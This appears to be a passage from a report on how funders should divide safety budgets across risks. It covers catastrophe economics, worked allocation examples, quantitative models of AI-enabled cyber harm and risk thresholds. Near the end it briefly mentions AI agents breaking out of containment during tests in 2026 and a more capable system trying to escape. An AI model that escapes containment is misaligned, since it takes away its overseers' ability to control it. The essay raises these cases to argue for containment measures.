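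The result is more about pandemics than AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for measures against pandemics, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious valuation, the AI spending would break even on its own if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. A government could accept that as a reason to spend $10 billion over a decade and still consider it absurd to spend 15.8% of GDP.

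### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Spending on that scale would also make preventing every other catastrophe harder to afford. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a country can be wrong to prevent two disasters even when preventing either one alone is worth the cost.

In the example, each disaster is certain to happen at a later date and would halve consumption. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer. Preventing one disaster costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. People would give up as much as 40% to prevent one, so each project is worthwhile when considered alone.

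| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one disaster is best. After giving up 35% to prevent the first, people would give up at most 33% of what remains to prevent the second, but preventing it costs 35%.

The second disaster also makes preventing the first more valuable. If only one disaster threatened, people would pay 33% to prevent it instead of 40%, because they would expect to be richer later and to miss the lost consumption less. A government also can't just start with the best project and work down the list. In Martin and Pindyck's example with three disasters, the best choice is to prevent the second and third but not the first, although the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. Mapping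 Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows that when they applied the method to seven real dangers, including viruses, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes, the choice depended on how risk-averse and patient society is.

The usual rule of funding every project that is worth its cost still works when the projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. AI safety funders are well within that range, since $1.85 billion is less than 0.01% of American GDP. Their projects compete instead because they share a fixed budget.

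### Dividing $100 million among three risks

Suppose a funder has $100 million a year to spend on three risks (all the figures are invented). Risk A causes frequent harm, as fraud does. Risk B has just caused a scandal. Risk C is a catastrophe that has never happened. Spending x million dollars on a risk averts harm worth

L × m × (1 − e^(−x/k))

Here L is the expected harm per year, m is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and k sets how quickly the returns diminish. Spending k million dollars removes about 63% of the removable harm.

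| Risk | L | m | k | Harm averted by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frequent harm | $400 million | 0.5 | 20 | $10 |
| B: recent scandal | $200 million | 0.6 | 20 | $6 |
| C: unprecedented catastrophe | $2,000 million | 0.1 | 50 | $4 |

The last column is L × m / k, the harm averted by the first dollar spent on each risk. Once a risk has received x in funding, the next dollar averts e^(−x/k) times as much as the first. To avert as much harm as possible, the funder should give each dollar to the risk where it will avert the most. The money goes to A first, then to A and B. C receives nothing until the funder has spent about $26 million, although it has the largest expected harm. When all $100 million has been spent, the last dollar given to each funded risk averts about $1.77 of harm.

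| Rule | A | B | C | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the scandal | $20 million | $70 million | $10 million | $279 million |
| Match expected harm | $15 million | $8 million | $77 million | $303 million |
| Equalise the return on the last dollar | $35 million | $24 million | $41 million | $361 million |

The funder who follows the scandal averts only 18 cents of harm with the last dollar spent on B, while another dollar spent on A would have averted $3.68. Dividing the money in proportion to expected harm is only a little better. It puts so much into C that the last dollar there averts 86 cents of harm, when it would have averted more than $4 if spent on either A or B.

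The scandal may be evidence that B is worse than the funder thought. In the earlier example, a single incident multiplied a weakly held estimate by two and a half. If the scandal did the same to the estimate of B's expected harm, a risk-based funder would raise B's share from $24 million to $39 million. But $70 million would be right only if the estimate rose to about $3.7 billion, nearly 19 times its old value.

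The figure for C is the least certain, and it has the most influence.

| Probability of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | $55 million | $45 million | $0 |
| As estimated | $35 million | $24 million | $41 million |
| Ten times higher | $9 million | $0 | $91 million |

The experts' estimates may well be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the incident records can't rule out an error that large. The example still supports a firm conclusion that giving B $70 million is a mistake, whatever the truth about C. It supports almost no conclusion about C itself. How to divide the rest of the money between familiar harms and an unprecedented catastrophe depends on the size of the risk from C, which nobody knows.

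### Paying for information first

The funder could try to find out that number before spending everything. Suppose the $2 billion estimate for C is the average of a 10-in-11 chance that the expected harm is $200 million and a 1-in-11 chance that it is $20 billion. Without further information, the best division is still 35/24/41, which averts $361 million on average.

If a $10 million study could reveal the truth, the funder would divide the remaining $90 million accordingly and avert an average of $414 million. The study would be worth buying for up to about $37 million, more than a third of the budget. But if it were right only 80% of the time, buying it for $10 million would raise the average to just $365 million, and a slightly more expensive study with that accuracy would be a waste. A study is also worthless if no result would change how the funder divides the money.

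So the best studies are those that could change a decision, and often these aren't about the most alarming danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests modeling how a danger leads to harm and looking for the model's largest uncertainties, because further tests would help most there. Near-miss reports with hours of use, described in the previous section, could supply some of the missing inputs.

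### Models of how AI misuse causes harm

The research organisation SaferAI has tried this for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues model nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimate the yearly harm from each type by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and multiply the chances of getting past each step.

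The researchers first estimate all these quantities for attackers without AI. Then they ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two standard hacking tests. This links the damage a model might do to something a company can measure before releasing it. The researchers approached 43 experts, nine of whom gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between.

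The experts covered only one of the nine types, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. On ransomware, the only type where the two could be compared, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised total harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

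In the models, the AI of October 2025 appeared to increase expected harm for seven of the nine types and reduce it for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which cut off the rare expensive attacks and lowered the average. A funder who relied on these two results would have moved money away from some of the most serious attacks because of how the language model set its ranges.

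Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their models' exact numbers. The models leave out how defenders might respond, and the method cannot handle an entirely new attack. The models are more useful for showing why people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may find that one expects many more attackers while the other expects each attack to do more damage, and these require different defences.

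*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to estimate the extra harm from giving the public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The central estimate is $67.9 billion a year. A $1.85 billion programme would pay for itself by preventing less than 3% of that harm.

The figure is very rough. It scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so it could range from about $14 billion to $136 billion from this input alone. The other inputs are the researchers' own judgements, and the estimate excludes any benefit from AI used in defence. About $50 billion of the total comes from common crimes like phishing, against which AI defences are probably strongest. If AI prevented three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues make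 a strong claim only about the comparison with $1 billion, the amount of damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. Their estimate for public access stays above $1 billion throughout the range, but it is a yearly total from many small crimes, while the law refers to a single incident.

They tried to do the same for biological weapons and found too little evidence to produce a number. Loss of control is even harder to quantify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to the lack of relevant historical data and warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Quantitative models therefore help most with harms like A in the example and less with C, where better estimates would change the budget most.

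### Limits on acceptable risk

A risk estimate has no effect unless somebody acts on it. A *risk threshold* is a limit, set in advance, on how likely and severe a harm is allowed to be. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are based on what a model can do.

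*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would exceed that limit, and then test its models for those abilities. The limit would guide the company's decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Without such a limit, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more danger from one ability than from another.

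One argument for risk thresholds is that measuring different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, allows safety resources to be allocated consistently. But consistent limits can still waste money. Suppose two risks are both slightly above the same limit, and one costs $1 million to bring below it while the other costs $100 million. A threshold requires both reductions. A funder comparing returns would start with the cheaper one and might find a better use for the $100 million. Thresholds are less useful to a donor with a fixed budget than to a company deciding whether to release a model, since the company imposes the danger on other people.

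Anterola and colleagues suggest a capability threshold that would still work if their own harm figures were wrong. Extra safeguards would apply once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model they list from before April 2026 had done so. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A rule like this relies on a result that outsiders can repeat, but someone still has to set the number of attempts and the computing budget, because models do better with more computing power.

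### What the numbers leave out

The Department of Homeland Security's scores for cities show how a precise figure can hide a bad method, and a table of AI risks scored to one decimal place could do the same. Giving a range for each input helps only if the people dividing the money use it. In the three-risk example, an honest report would list B's recommended share as at most $45 million, if the estimates for A and B are right, and C's as anything from nothing to $91 million, so that a committee could argue openly about C.

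The numbers are also easy to manipulate. Whoever estimates the probability of C controls most of the budget. A researcher who works on C has a reason to raise the estimate, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to lower it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate each step on the way to a disaster, so that no one person can easily steer the overall estimate. They also suggest using outside assessors and having regulators check the results, perhaps by making their own estimates. These measures don't help if everyone involved shares the same mistaken assumptions.

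Expected harm also leaves out who gets hurt and whether somebody wronged them. A schoolgirl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her has a claim to protection even if the same money would avert more harm elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only American lives, although most of the people their measures would save live in other countries. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds tend to favor total welfare over individual rights, but note that rules can allow for other principles. American oil and gas plants, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

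A funder can treat such a right as a minimum and calculate how much it reduces averted harm. If fairness to B's victims requires at least $40 million for B, the best division of the other $60 million brings total averted harm to about $349 million, compared with $361 million without the minimum. Whether the guarantee is worth the $12 million difference is a moral question outside the formula, but people can discuss it more honestly when they know the size of the loss.

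A table of separate risks can also undervalue the many measures that work against several risks at once, because it splits their benefits across rows. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million and would avert $8 million of harm from A, $6 million from B and $8 million from C. It isn't worth its cost against any one of them. But it would avert $22 million of harm in total, while taking $10 million from the existing work would give up only about $19 million of averted harm, so the funder should buy it. The portable generators also worked against several risks, which was their advantage over the sea wall after Fukushima.

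Such measures also depend less on guesses about catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley point out that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this would remove a fifth of an observed risk. Preventing something far worse would be an additional benefit. AI safety funders could look for similar cases. For example, containing agents during tests would prevent break-ins like those of 2026 and might also help against a more capable system that was trying to escape.

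### Rules for the next incident

Funders and agencies could adopt three habits that would bring their budgets closer to a risk-based allocation, even though few will ever solve equations to calculate one.

A funder can keep a reserve for surprises. Without one, it has to take money from other work after an incident, usually in a hurry. In the example, leaving $10 million unspent forgoes about $19 million in averted harm in a quiet year. If a new danger appeared for which the first $10 million would avert $75 million of harm, the reserve would be worth keeping as long as such dangers appeared at least once every four years. The loss is smaller if the funder can carry unused money forward. The funder should also decide in advance what the reserve is for, such as failures that reveal something new, or it will spend the reserve on the most recent scandal every year.

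Emergency measures should have a review date, so that fear of blame doesn't keep them going, as it may have done with the airport shoe rule. If someone has to decide to keep a rule, its supporters have to explain what it still prevents. Automatic expiry would be riskier, because a legislature might let a good AI rule lapse once people had forgotten the incident. The review should come once there is evidence to learn from. After a year of its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, OpenAI could compare how many alerts were real with how much work it lost to the pauses.

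Before a measure is funded, someone should also write down how much risk it is meant to remove. The estimate can be short, as long as it gives the cost, the harms in question, a range for the risk reduction, and the evidence that would change it. Suppose a company plans a $20 million monitoring team and thinks it would remove 1% to 5% of an expected harm of $500 million to $5 billion a year. The benefit is then between $5 million and $250 million a year, so the team might not be worth its cost. It would break even by removing 1% of $2 billion or 4% of $500 million, and the company can ask its engineers which of those they believe. The company can also revisit the estimate a year later, when the incident that prompted the team is no longer in the news.
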